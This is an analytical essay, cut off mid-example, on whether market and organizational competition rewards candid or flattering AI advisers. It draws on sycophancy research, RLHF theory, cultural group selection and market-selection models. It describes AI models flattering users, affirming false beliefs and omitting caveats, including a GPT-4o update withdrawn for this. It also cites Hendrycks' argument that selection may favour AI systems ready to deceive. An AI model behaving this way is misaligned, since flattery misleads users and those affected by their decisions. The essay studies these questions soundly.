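# Do competitive pressures reward organizations that deploy candid rather than flattering AI?

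## What counts as candid AI, and how competition could reward or punish it

People now ask large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on business plans, medical worries and arguments at home. A candid AI gives the answer the evidence supports, even when the user will dislike it. A flattering AI shifts the substance of its answer toward what the user already believes or wants, or gives work more praise than it deserves. Researchers call this sycophancy.

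The companies that build AI advisers compete for customers, and the organizations that use these advisers compete for sales or public money. Whether this competition makes candid advisers more or less common depends on two questions that people often merge: whether candid advice leads to better decisions, and whether better decisions determine which organizations survive, grow and attract imitators. If success depends on something else, candid advisers could improve every decision they inform and still become less common.

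### Substance and tone

Agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where the AI should have corrected or at least qualified the user's claim. They also identify the opposite fault, inappropriate pushback, where the AI strongly challenges a true claim, so a contrarian AI is no more candid than a flattering one.

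Flattery doesn't require a false statement, since an adviser can say only true things and omit one that matters. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a hope or a picture of themselves. The answer shifts toward that cue. The shift makes the answer less accurate or complete, for example by dropping a caveat or leaving a premise unexamined. Politeness and sympathy alone don't meet the test.

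Suppose a job applicant pastes in a cover letter, says she is proud of it and asks whether it is ready. The advertisement requires two years' experience, which she has, but the letter doesn't mention it. A candid and warm adviser might answer, "You write well, but the letter isn't ready. The advert asks for two years' experience and you haven't mentioned yours." A candid and cold adviser might say, "No. The advert requires two years' experience. The letter mentions none." A flattering adviser might say, "You should be proud. It's polished, confident and ready to go." Both candid answers tell the applicant what she needs to fix.

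Warmth is a friendly tone, and it can go with candour or with flattery. The distinction matters for competition because people like warmth for its own sake. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people pairs of replies to someone who had described a personal conflict online. Both replies said the person was in the wrong, but one was a gentler version of the other that showed more willingness to engage with the person's side. When the original came from a human commenter, often a harsh one, the gentler version scored 1.5 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. When the original came from an AI model, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because the models were already fairly gentle. Some of the apparent demand for flattery may therefore be demand for politeness, which a candid adviser can also offer.

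Warmth and flattery are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models on friendlier versions of ordinary answers. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Retraining in a cold style did no comparable damage. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, so a company choosing a model by those scores would have missed the change.

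Having a model reach its verdict before it softens the wording seems to limit deference to the user. Isley and colleagues measured deference by giving a model the same conflict twice, once in the user's own voice and once as a neutral account. A score of 0.5 means the verdict did not depend on who was telling the story, and a higher score means it leaned toward the user. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score was 0.48 when the model reached its verdict first and softened the wording afterwards. The result covers only one kind of advice and one measure, but it shows that a developer can sell a warmer model without making it much more likely to side with the user.

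### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

Developers commonly train a model on text and then refine it with human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and the adjustment strengthens it.

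Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described). Take a question in which the user has made a mistake, and let *p* be the share of the model's answers that go along with it before this stage of training. Then, in an idealized version of the training:

change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

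Here *m*₁ is the average weight that training gives to agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the average for correcting answers, and *Z* is the average over all answers. The weight grows exponentially with the reward. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one, training at unit strength raises agreement to 73%. If the model has reliable factual knowledge and starts out agreeing with the mistake only 2% of the time, the same training raises agreement to about 5%. If correcting answers score higher, training reduces flattery by the same arithmetic.

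Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

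Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters' preference for agreeable answers is smaller and depends more on the setting. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection of ratings, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which researchers designed to capture diverse values across five countries. So the pressure to flatter depends a good deal on whom a developer asks and what it asks them, and a developer can change both.

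### Three parties and three places of competition

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organization that uses it, such as a bank that gives it to its loan officers. The user is the person who takes the advice. Someone with a private subscription is both deployer and user. The consequences often fall on other people, such as shareholders, patients or taxpayers.

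Competition acts first where users choose a product, and a dissatisfied user can switch chatbots in a minute. Even a developer with firm views on honesty has to compete for these users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, calls for an honest model and also says that commercial success pays for the company's research. OpenAI's written rules, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), tell its models to act like a "firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise. Those rules were in force in April 2025, when the company released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it four days later because it flattered users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that developers have little reason to curb flattery, since participants in their experiments preferred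 it.

Retailers, insurers and hospital groups compete partly on the quality of their decisions, and they use AI advice in more and more of them. Public bodies rarely go bankrupt, but they compete for budgets, staff and legal authority, which ministers and legislators grant.

### Approval and results

In selection, variants that do better by some measure become more common. For this to happen, AI advisers, or the ways organizations use them, must differ in candour (variation). Those differences must persist (inheritance). They can do so when a developer reuses its rating data for the next model, a firm keeps its habits, or other firms copy whoever appears to be doing best (called payoff-biased imitation in research on cultural evolution). The differences must also affect who survives, grows or is imitated (differential success).

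An AI adviser's candour can help explain which firm in an industry wins only if firms use advisers that differ in candour. On the measure of deference in moral advice that Isley and colleagues used, three leading models from three companies scored nearly the same, between 0.47 and 0.50. If every firm consults much the same model, firms would differ only in the instructions they give it and in whether they listen to its advice.

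Whether competition rewards candor depends most on how success is measured. Advisers and practices can spread through approval, meaning how much users, clients or superiors like the advice when they receive it, or through results, meaning how the decisions turn out. People choose among chatbots mostly by approval, though a programmer whose code crashes sees the result within seconds. Firms in principle compete on results, but a manager may choose the firm's adviser, and that manager's career may depend on pleasing a board. Government agencies depend heavily on the approval of the politicians above them. Elections can reward or punish those politicians for results, but voters often credit or blame the wrong people.

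### A weak expansion plan

Suppose a regional manager at a chain of physiotherapy clinics wants to open four more in a neighbouring city. The manager assumes the new clinics will fill their appointment books in six months, but the chain's last three openings took eighteen. The plan has a 30% chance of gaining $2 million and a 70% chance of losing $3 million, an average loss of $1.5 million. The manager consults an AI adviser before the plan goes to the board.

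A candid and warm adviser says that the city is a sensible choice, points to the eighteen months, shows how the delay affects the cash balance and suggests opening one clinic first. The manager is disappointed but quite possibly revises the plan. A candid and cold adviser gives the same figures in two lines. This may annoy the manager enough to ask someone else, in which case the correct advice has changed nothing. The flattering adviser calls the plan bold and well argued, improves the prose and offers a slogan for the launch. The manager is delighted and gives the answer a thumbs-up, and the board approves the fluent, confident document.

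If the clinics fail, the owners lose money and the staff hired for them lose their jobs, but the manager may not suffer. By the time the accounts show the loss, in the second year, the manager may have a bigger job because of the launch. The developer has collected its subscription throughout. A rival has also opened across the street and rents have risen, so the failure has several plausible explanations, and nobody has kept the conversation with the adviser. In the three cases out of ten where the clinics prosper, the flattering adviser seems to have judged well.

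The benefit of candour is even harder to see because it is an avoided loss, and the chain's accounts don't show what it would have lost on the clinics it didn't open.

Repetition would help, but slowly. Suppose the chain makes one such decision a year, and its profits swing by about $4 million a year for unrelated reasons. The cost of bad advice grows by $1.5 million a year, while the random swings partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time. The cost would take about seven years to overtake the typical total swing, even ignoring the luck in the plans themselves. A bank that lends to several hundred such chains could notice the difference within a year, but only if it knew which adviser each chain used.

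Selection by results can work even if nobody traces the loss to the adviser. If chains with flattering advisers close more often, candid advisers become more common among the survivors. Imitation is more demanding because the imitators have to copy the right thing. Timing is a problem for both. Firms fail over years, while developers replace their models every few months, so the adviser that encouraged the four clinics may be long gone from the market when the chain fails. For either process to work, the chain's habit of choosing similar advisers would have to persist.

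### Why candour might win, and why comfort might

Competition could reward candid AI because errors waste money, lose votes and sometimes kill people, and the people in charge know it. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, made much of this case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast. He argued that leaders who already hold power want policies that work, and can act on good advice without first persuading everyone else. Science won its place in a similar way. Its early practitioners had only theoretical reasons to trust the method, but it produced discoveries that others could see and use, and the institutions that relied on it grew. Open dishonesty is also unpopular; even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth". Shulman thinks candid AI could even win on approval, because an official who fears blame can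 point to an adviser that everyone knows to be honest, and a politician who ignores such an adviser looks worse when things go wrong.

The argument that competition rewards flattery is that users' approval comes sooner than results and is easier to measure. Users react to an answer as soon as they read it, and a developer can collect millions of these reactions and train on them. The results of following the advice come later, depend partly on luck, and are spread among clients who keep them private. A flattering adviser has already won the customer by the time bad results could count against it. Shulman concedes part of this in the 80,000 Hours interview, noting that where news outlets compete, people seem to prefer those that affirm their prejudices. Few would buy a service that promised to lie to them, but many might accept one that thinly disguised its dishonesty, such as an AI that reasons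 normally about plumbing and code but makes an exception for the user's religion or politics.

Either side of the debate can cite *Pravda*. Demand for advice that appears honest rewards honesty only where buyers can tell honest advice from advice that merely appears so, and much therefore depends on how quickly and easily they can check. Checking code takes seconds, checking a plan to open clinics takes two years, and checking a foreign policy may take decades.

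If AI advisers come to inform a large share of decisions, a slight lean toward agreement would cause the same kind of error in thousands of organizations at once. The error could also become harder to correct. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI may change the way people form beliefs, argues that feedback loops could push the quality of public reasoning well above or well below anything in history. Good advisers help people recognize the next good one, while users who are flattered have less reason to look. Shulman's best guess, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that the technology will end up hugely favouring the truth. But he worries that a regime could notice that some AI systems weaken its followers' faith while others strengthen it, order more of the strengthening kind, and then rely on those systems for its own advice.

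## Models of how norms spread between competing groups

A manager who takes candid advice may lose a promotion, even though the company gains from the better decision. Anthropologists and biologists have long studied this conflict between individual and group interests in other settings. Courage in battle, for example, helps a tribe but endangers the people who show it. One explanation for how such norms become common is cultural group selection, in which groups that hold them outlast other groups, outgrow them or attract imitators. Though developed to explain human cooperation, the theory also provides models that researchers can use to estimate when and how quickly competition between organizations could spread candour.

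### Extinction and imitation

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated how often real groups disappear, using ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where neighbouring clans often fought. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the share of clans that went extinct per generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% among different peoples, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis and colleagues calculated that, at such rates, a norm that helped groups survive would need 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups in a region.

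When a defeated clan went extinct, most of its members usually fled and joined other clans (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich 2002, *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*). Because the refugees brought their genes with them, selection on genes was very weak, but they tended to adopt their hosts' customs. Bankrupt companies break up in much the same way, and their staff learn the routines of new employers.

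A rough calculation gives a similar number of centuries. Suppose clans with a helpful norm never die out, clans without it die out at the median rate of 16.7% per generation, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, in each 25-year generation. The norm takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. If it only cuts the risk of extinction by a fifth, the same spread takes about 2,800 years. If 10% of companies with flattering advisers and 8% of companies with candid advisers close each year, those with candid advisers would need two centuries to grow from 10% of the industry to 90%.

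The New Guinea records show how fast selection could have worked, but they contain little about which customs distinguished the winners from the losers. Richerson and colleagues find a better case in the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, held together larger tribes, which could send more men into a dispute. The Nuer expanded into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

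Norms can spread much faster if people copy successful neighbours. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, extended a standard model of imitation within one group to many groups in contact. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, describes their example about alcohol. Drinking harms people in the long run, but some drink anyway because they care mostly about the present. Where puritans are common, their disapproval makes drinking less attractive, and the community as a whole does better. Puritans and tolerant people also irritate each other, so an isolated community settles on one norm or the other, and a tolerant community can keep the worse norm. Contact with a thriving puritan community can lead it to switch.

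Consider a hypothetical company where two candid colleagues who work together each earn 1.2, two flatterers each earn 1.0, and people in a mixed pair each earn 0.8. Candid staff earn more than flatterers only when they make up more than a third of the company, so a lone candid employee, who earns 0.8, soon conforms. Suppose the staff also compare themselves with people at a neighbouring candid company, who earn 1.2. They copy people who earn more than they do, and are more likely to do so when the gap is larger. If more than about 7% of all their comparisons are with the neighbours, enough staff become candid to take the company past the one-third threshold, after which candour spreads without outside help. The converted company can then influence the next one, so candour can spread between companies without any of them going bankrupt. Imitation also lets a group combine good norms that arose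 in different places.

But people can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas with bookkeeping among the gangs of fishers who defend stretches of the coast. Neighbours can see an antenna on a boat and buy one, but they can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it may spread only if gangs without it fail or gangs with it expand. A company's use of candid advice is more like the bookkeeping. Rivals can find out which AI product the company buys, but not whether its managers act on unwelcome answers, so they may buy the same product without acting on such answers themselves.

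### Selection between firms and drift inside them

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates change caused by selection from change that happens for other reasons. Applied to firms of equal size, it reads:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *z*) / *W̄* + E(*W* Δ*z*) / *W̄*

- *z* is a firm's share of candid practice, for example the share of its decisions in which it seeks and uses candid advice. *z̄* is the average across firms, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one period to the next.
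- *W* is the firm's success, meaning its size in the next period relative to its size now, and *W̄* is the average success. (In a financial market, the corresponding measure would be a trader's wealth.)
- Cov(*W*, *z*) is the covariance of success and candour. It is positive when candid firms tend to grow more. The first term is therefore selection between firms.
- Δ*z* is the change in candid practice inside a firm, and E is the average across firms. Multiplying by *W* gives more weight to firms that grow. The second term is therefore change inside firms.

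Suppose half the firms in an industry have a candid share of 0.8 and a success of 1.05, and the other half have 0.2 and 1.00. The average candid share is 0.5 and average success is 1.025. The covariance between the two is 0.0075, and dividing it by 1.025 gives 0.0073. Selection between firms therefore raises the average candid share by about 0.7 percentage points per period.

A five-point advantage in growth is large in most industries, yet a small drift toward flattery inside firms can cancel its effect. If every firm becomes less candid by one percentage point per period, average candour falls by about 0.3 points even though the candid firms grow faster. A shift toward flattery in eight decisions out of a thousand is enough to reverse the trend. If only the candid firms drift, because the others have less candour to lose, the reversal takes a drift of about 1.4 points. Even without drift,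 candid firms would need 90 periods to grow from a tenth of the industry to nine tenths.

Many ordinary events could cause such a drift, and they would not have to happen often. A manager might switch to a more agreeable adviser, a department might promote people who bring good news, or a developer might retrain its model on users' ratings. Competition between firms can therefore sustain candour only where firms also reward it internally, or where the penalty for bad decisions is much larger than in this example.

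### How honest laboratories came to use worse methods

The practices that selection favours also depend on what counts as success. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models researchers whose careers depend on how many papers they publish. All the researchers are honest, and none changes methods to get ahead. Their methods still get worse over time, because laboratories that publish more also train more of the next generation.

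The model has 100 laboratories. Each has a power *P*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and an effort *e*, which stands for rigour and runs from 1 to 100. Its false-positive rate α, the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, is:

α = *P* / (1 + (1 − *P*)*e*)

Every laboratory starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort (*e*) of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. More effort makes studies take longer, so the chance that a laboratory begins a new study in a given period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. This chance is 62.5% at the start and 100% at the lowest effort. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and reject every negative one.

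By these numbers, a careful laboratory with the starting values runs about 62 studies in 100 periods and publishes five true findings and three false ones. A careless laboratory with the same power but the lowest effort runs 100 studies, has a false-positive rate of 67%, and publishes eight true findings and 60 false ones. The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers. Most of the difference comes from false positives, and only a small part comes from working faster.

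In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the oldest of ten randomly drawn laboratories closes at the end of each period. From another ten drawn at random, the laboratory with the most accumulated credit for publications founds a successor, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model for a million periods. When they held power constant and let effort vary, effort collapsed and false discoveries multiplied. When they held effort constant and let power vary, laboratories ended up with methods that gave a positive result every time.

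Smaldino and McElreath then tested replication, the standard remedy, under generous assumptions. A laboratory could always publish a repeat of an earlier study, for half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the paper had earned. Replications rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Forcing laboratories to devote half their studies to replication only slowed the decline.

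A simpler version of the model, with two types of laboratory and no evolution, showed why such a harsh penalty failed. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher on average than careless ones, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories that escaped exposure by luck. In the full model, the top scorers started the new laboratories, so average scores had little effect on which practices spread.

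The same thing can happen when companies imitate winners. Suppose every careful company in an industry earns 10, while nine in ten reckless companies earn 5 and the tenth earns 30. The reckless companies earn 7.5 on average, but anyone who copies the industry's most successful company will copy a reckless one. A flattering adviser that approves bold plans could spread this way even if it loses money for most of its users.

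Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real science, using 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies reviewed had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that figure hadn't risen despite five decades of appeals for larger samples. This fits the model, but researchers may also have cut corners knowingly, and Smaldino and McElreath think both probably contributed. They add that plenty of science is still good, in part because careers also depend on the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues.

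A developer that tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up ratings is selecting on a measure similar to publication counts in science. The product may end up flattering even if all the engineers want an honest one. The developer can correct this more easily than science can, because it can test versions for flattery before release and reject those that fail, whereas thousands of hiring committees would have to change their criteria. But it may lose users to a rival that doesn't screen for flattery.

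### When overconfidence pays

Selection by results doesn't always favour accurate beliefs either. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two rivals who each decide whether to claim a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, that rival gets it for nothing. If both do, each pays a cost *c* and the stronger one wins. Each claims the prize only if it believes itself to be the stronger. Each misjudges the other's strength by an amount ε, too high or too low with equal probability, and may also have a bias *k* about its own strength, positive for the overconfident and negative for the underconfident. A rival's expected payoff is:

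*p*₁(*r* − *c*) − *p*₂*c* + *p*₃*r*

Here *p*₁ is the chance of winning a contest, *p*₂ the chance of losing one, and *p*₃ the chance of taking the prize unopposed.

The outcome depends on the ratio of prize to cost, *r*/*c*. Above 3/2, everyone ends up overconfident, with a bias equal to ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident rivals can persist, and so can a population with accurate beliefs if the errors about rivals are small enough. Below 1/3, underconfidence does well. Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors that followed a bell curve. In those simulations, overconfidence won when *r*/*c* exceeded about 0.7 and underconfidence won below that, so accurate beliefs were stable only at the threshold itself. The winning bias was larger when rivals knew less about each other.

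Overconfident rivals gain by claiming prizes that stronger but more cautious opponents leave alone, and by not giving up contests they would have won. A company with a flattering adviser might gain in both ways.

However, the advantage depends on the rule that a rival claims the prize only when it thinks itself stronger. Suppose a company could enter a market worth $3 million, and a price war would cost each entrant $1 million. A candid adviser correctly puts the chance of beating the other entrant at 40%. Entering is still worthwhile even if the rival is certain to fight, because 40% of $3 million is $1.2 million, more than the cost. A flattering adviser would also get the company to enter, by calling it the stronger competitor, but the candid adviser would keep it out if the chance fell to 30%. Johnson and Fowler describe overconfidence as a shortcut that replaces a much harder calculation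 of risk. AI makes that calculation easy, so companies that use candid AI well should need the shortcut less.

Confidence may also raise morale or deter competitors, but the model includes neither effect. The model also does not apply to errors unrelated to a contest. For example, a chain of clinics that overestimates how quickly its appointments will fill does not take anything from a rival by doing so.

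### Objections to cultural group selection

Early versions of the theory relied on conformity. If newcomers copy the majority even when doing so disadvantages them, groups stay different from one another and selection can act on those differences. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, finds little evidence that people conform when cooperation is at stake. In experimental games they tended to copy whoever earned the most, and since the highest earners were often the most selfish, copying reduced cooperation. *Why humans might help strangers* reports that in some mathematical models conformity makes altruistic helping harder to evolve.

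Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) replied that the critics' models had people moving between groups too quickly compared with how fast they adapt to local norms. Where people adapt quickly, groups remain distinct. Most companies seem to fit this description, since they can hold newcomers to their norms through pay, promotion and dismissal without relying on an instinct to conform.

Cooperative groups also lose part of their advantage when similar groups are neighbours, because they then compete mainly with each other. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that this makes it harder, but not impossible, for cooperation that requires sacrifice to evolve. Candid firms that compete mostly with other candid firms would face the same problem.

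Collins doubts that the imitation model describes group selection. A norm that spreads within a new group after a few people have copied it must benefit those people, so individual advantage may explain most of the spread. Boyd replies, in a response Smith quotes, that the theory concerns competition between groups whose arrangements are already stable, and that it doesn't predict altruism. In this theory, self-interest keeps each norm in place, and competition between groups determines which norms become common.

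If a company rewards employees who report problems, candour serves their interests and can survive a long period of weak competition. If candour costs employees their bonuses, it can last only while rivals keep up the pressure. Smith similarly argues that costly institutions sustained by competition between groups would probably become simpler without it.

A stated norm may also differ from what people do. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. A company that praises candour in its handbook may likewise buy flattering AI advisers, in which case rivals will gain nothing by copying the handbook.

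Field evidence also supports the theory. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, questioned 759 people from nine clans in four pastoral peoples of Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with outsiders whose culture resembled their own, as the theory predicts. The result is suggestive, but people might find it easier to cooperate with those who share their expectations regardless of how their groups have competed. There is also some evidence that competition between firms raises trust. Smith accepts that larger and better organized societies have often displaced smaller ones, and mainly disputes the psychology that some versions of the theory assume.

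### Cultural drift and the long run

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition between whole cultures has become too weak to keep them adaptive, meaning good at surviving and reproducing. He says hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Wars and famines destroy fewer societies than they used to, while activists and rapid economic growth change customs faster than ever. Hanson argues in *Culture-Oriented History* that much of this change is close to random. Random change usually makes a well-adapted culture worse, since most possible changes are harmful. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a restatement by a sympathetic but puzzled reader, gives falling birth rates as Hanson's main example.

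Calling the change random is questionable. Birth rates have fallen in many countries, which looks more like the result of individuals pursuing their own goals than of chance. Either kind of change would belong to the second term of Price's equation, and selection between groups might still be too weak to offset it. Companies are less exposed to this problem than cultures because they still differ from one another and still go bankrupt. Hanson is mainly concerned with customs that are hard to vary within a culture.

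Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection among AI systems to be strong. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies and armed forces will keep adopting whichever systems give them an advantage, and will hand over more decisions to them to avoid falling behind. He holds that AI systems meet the conditions for selection, and expects the process to favour selfish traits, including a readiness to deceive people when that is advantageous. This is compatible with Hanson's view, since selection can be strong between products even if it is weak between cultures. But whether deception is advantageous depends on how well buyers can detect it. Hendrycks also proposes safeguards that would change what succeeds, such as building AI systems with better motives and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

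Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and competition may reward organizations for results that do people little good. Accurate advice could then spread even as it helps organizations pursue goals that most people don't share. Selection by results would still favour candour toward whoever directs the organization, but it would offer no assurance to customers or citizens.

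### When competitors rent the same adviser

If most firms rent the same few AI models, they may differ less in candour, which would weaken selection between them because selection can act only on differences. This is an inference from the group-competition models, and the papers presenting them don't test it.

Price's equation gives a rough estimate of how much selection for candour would weaken if all the firms used the same AI adviser. In the earlier example, the two kinds of firm differed by 0.6 in candid share and by 0.05 in success. Suppose half the difference in candour came from their AI advisers. If all the firms switch to the same adviser, the gap in candour shrinks to 0.3. If success depends on candour as before, the gap in success also halves, to 0.025. Because both gaps have halved, selection falls to a quarter of its former strength, from 0.7 percentage points per period to about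 0.2. A much smaller drift toward flattery would then reverse the trend.

Having few suppliers reduces the variation in candour among firms less than one might expect. If firms divide evenly among three models, and each model's candour is an independent draw from the range that a larger market would offer, two-thirds of the variance remains on average. Similarity among the models is a larger danger. The three that Isley and colleagues compared were alike in their deference to users, and developers that train on similar text, hire similar raters and study one another's products may well converge on other measures too.

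If the shared adviser is good, a firm that ignores it loses more, so a firm's own habits in using it may matter more than before. The inference is therefore stronger for the AI model's candour than for that of the organization using it.

New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which means that whole cultures have rarely disappeared there, even though clans often did. Turchin argues that mountains and forests kept wars small, so clans mostly fought others with the same language and culture. A defeat therefore didn't usually make any culture less common. Similarly, companies that rent the same AI model could drive one another out of business for decades without making that model less common.

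A shared supplier also makes sudden change possible, because when a developer updates its model, the adviser's behaviour changes for every customer at once. In the original example, an update that lowered candour by five percentage points across the industry would undo about seven periods of selection. Firms that use the same adviser differ less, so in their case it would undo about 27 periods. An update that raised candour by five points would match the gains from the same number of periods. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on whether developers choose their updates by approval or by results.

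## Models of whether markets favour accurate beliefs

Economists also argue that competition removes bad practices, even when firms don't copy each other. If firms with accurate beliefs earn more, they can invest more, and in time they should own most of an industry. The argument began as a loose analogy with natural selection. Later economists turned it into theorems, which can be used to estimate how much a firm in a given market loses by making a particular error.

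### Survival without foresight

Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms don't have to calculate well for competition to favour good decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, though none of them knew it had petrol.

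In a 1953 essay quoted in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), Milton Friedman argued that firms whose behaviour happens to maximize profit prosper and expand, while others lose resources and survive only if someone outside supplies more. He concluded that economists could assume firms act as if they maximized profit, however their managers actually make decisions.

Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm needs only positive profits to survive. It earns them by doing better than its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. If every firm in an industry used a flattering adviser, the least misled firms would still thrive.

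He also gave luck a large role. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So if a company has prospered for decades on flattering advice, that is weak evidence that the advice helped, unless we know how many similar companies failed.

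Firms also can't easily find out by experiment which choice is better. Trial and error works only if a firm can compare its result with what another choice would have produced, and Alchian thought that a changing environment makes this impossible. For example, a chain that first tries a candid adviser in the year a recession begins will learn little about how the adviser affected its results.

### Objections from the theory of the firm

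The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an industry. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. He and Richard Nelson later built a model in which the claim holds. In this model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable and eventually dominates. But they also warned that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions, as Blume and Easley recount in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). For example, bold firms may earn the most in a boom and the least in a slump.

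Winter also stresses that large firms run mostly on routines and rarely calculate each choice afresh. Routines persist, which helps selection, but competition acts on the whole firm. A chain with poor advice can therefore outlast a better-advised rival if it has much better locations.

The most profitable firms are not always the most likely to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), as summarized by Blume and Easley, studied firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends. These firms keep limited reserves, and a run of losses will almost surely exhaust those reserves eventually. Firms that pay out less may survive indefinitely. A company with a flattering adviser and large reserves could therefore outlast a better-advised one that pays its profits to shareholders.

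Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that firms with market power can also survive by giving up profit if this hurts their rivals more. A retailer whose adviser encourages it to open too many shops may lose money on them and still ruin a more careful competitor.

### When wealth flows to the accurate

The modern theorems concern investors. In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) showed that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out those who don't. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to a broad class of economies with complete markets. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible outcome, so anyone who thinks others are too optimistic can bet against them.

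The discount factor β measures patience as the weight a person gives to the next period relative to this one. If everyone has the same β, any people with correct beliefs end up with all the wealth. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives unless the economy grows or shrinks without limit.

When nobody is exactly right, the theorems need a measure of how wrong each person is. They use relative entropy:

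*I* = Σ *p*ₛ ln(*p*ₛ / *q*ₛ)

Here *p*ₛ is the true probability of outcome *s*, *q*ₛ is the probability the person assigns to it, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means that the terms for all outcomes are added up. Relative entropy is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Each person then has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − *I*

Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses almost everything.

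### A firm that believes 80% when the truth is 60%

Blume and Easley's simplest case can be illustrated by two firms in a business where demand is strong in 60% of periods and weak in the rest. One firm knows this, but a flattering adviser has persuaded the other that demand is strong 80% of the time. Each has 100 to invest and divides it between the two outcomes according to its beliefs, so the accurate firm puts 60 on strong demand and 40 on weak demand, while the flattered firm puts 80 and 20. The firms then split the combined 200 in proportion to what each put on the outcome that occurred.

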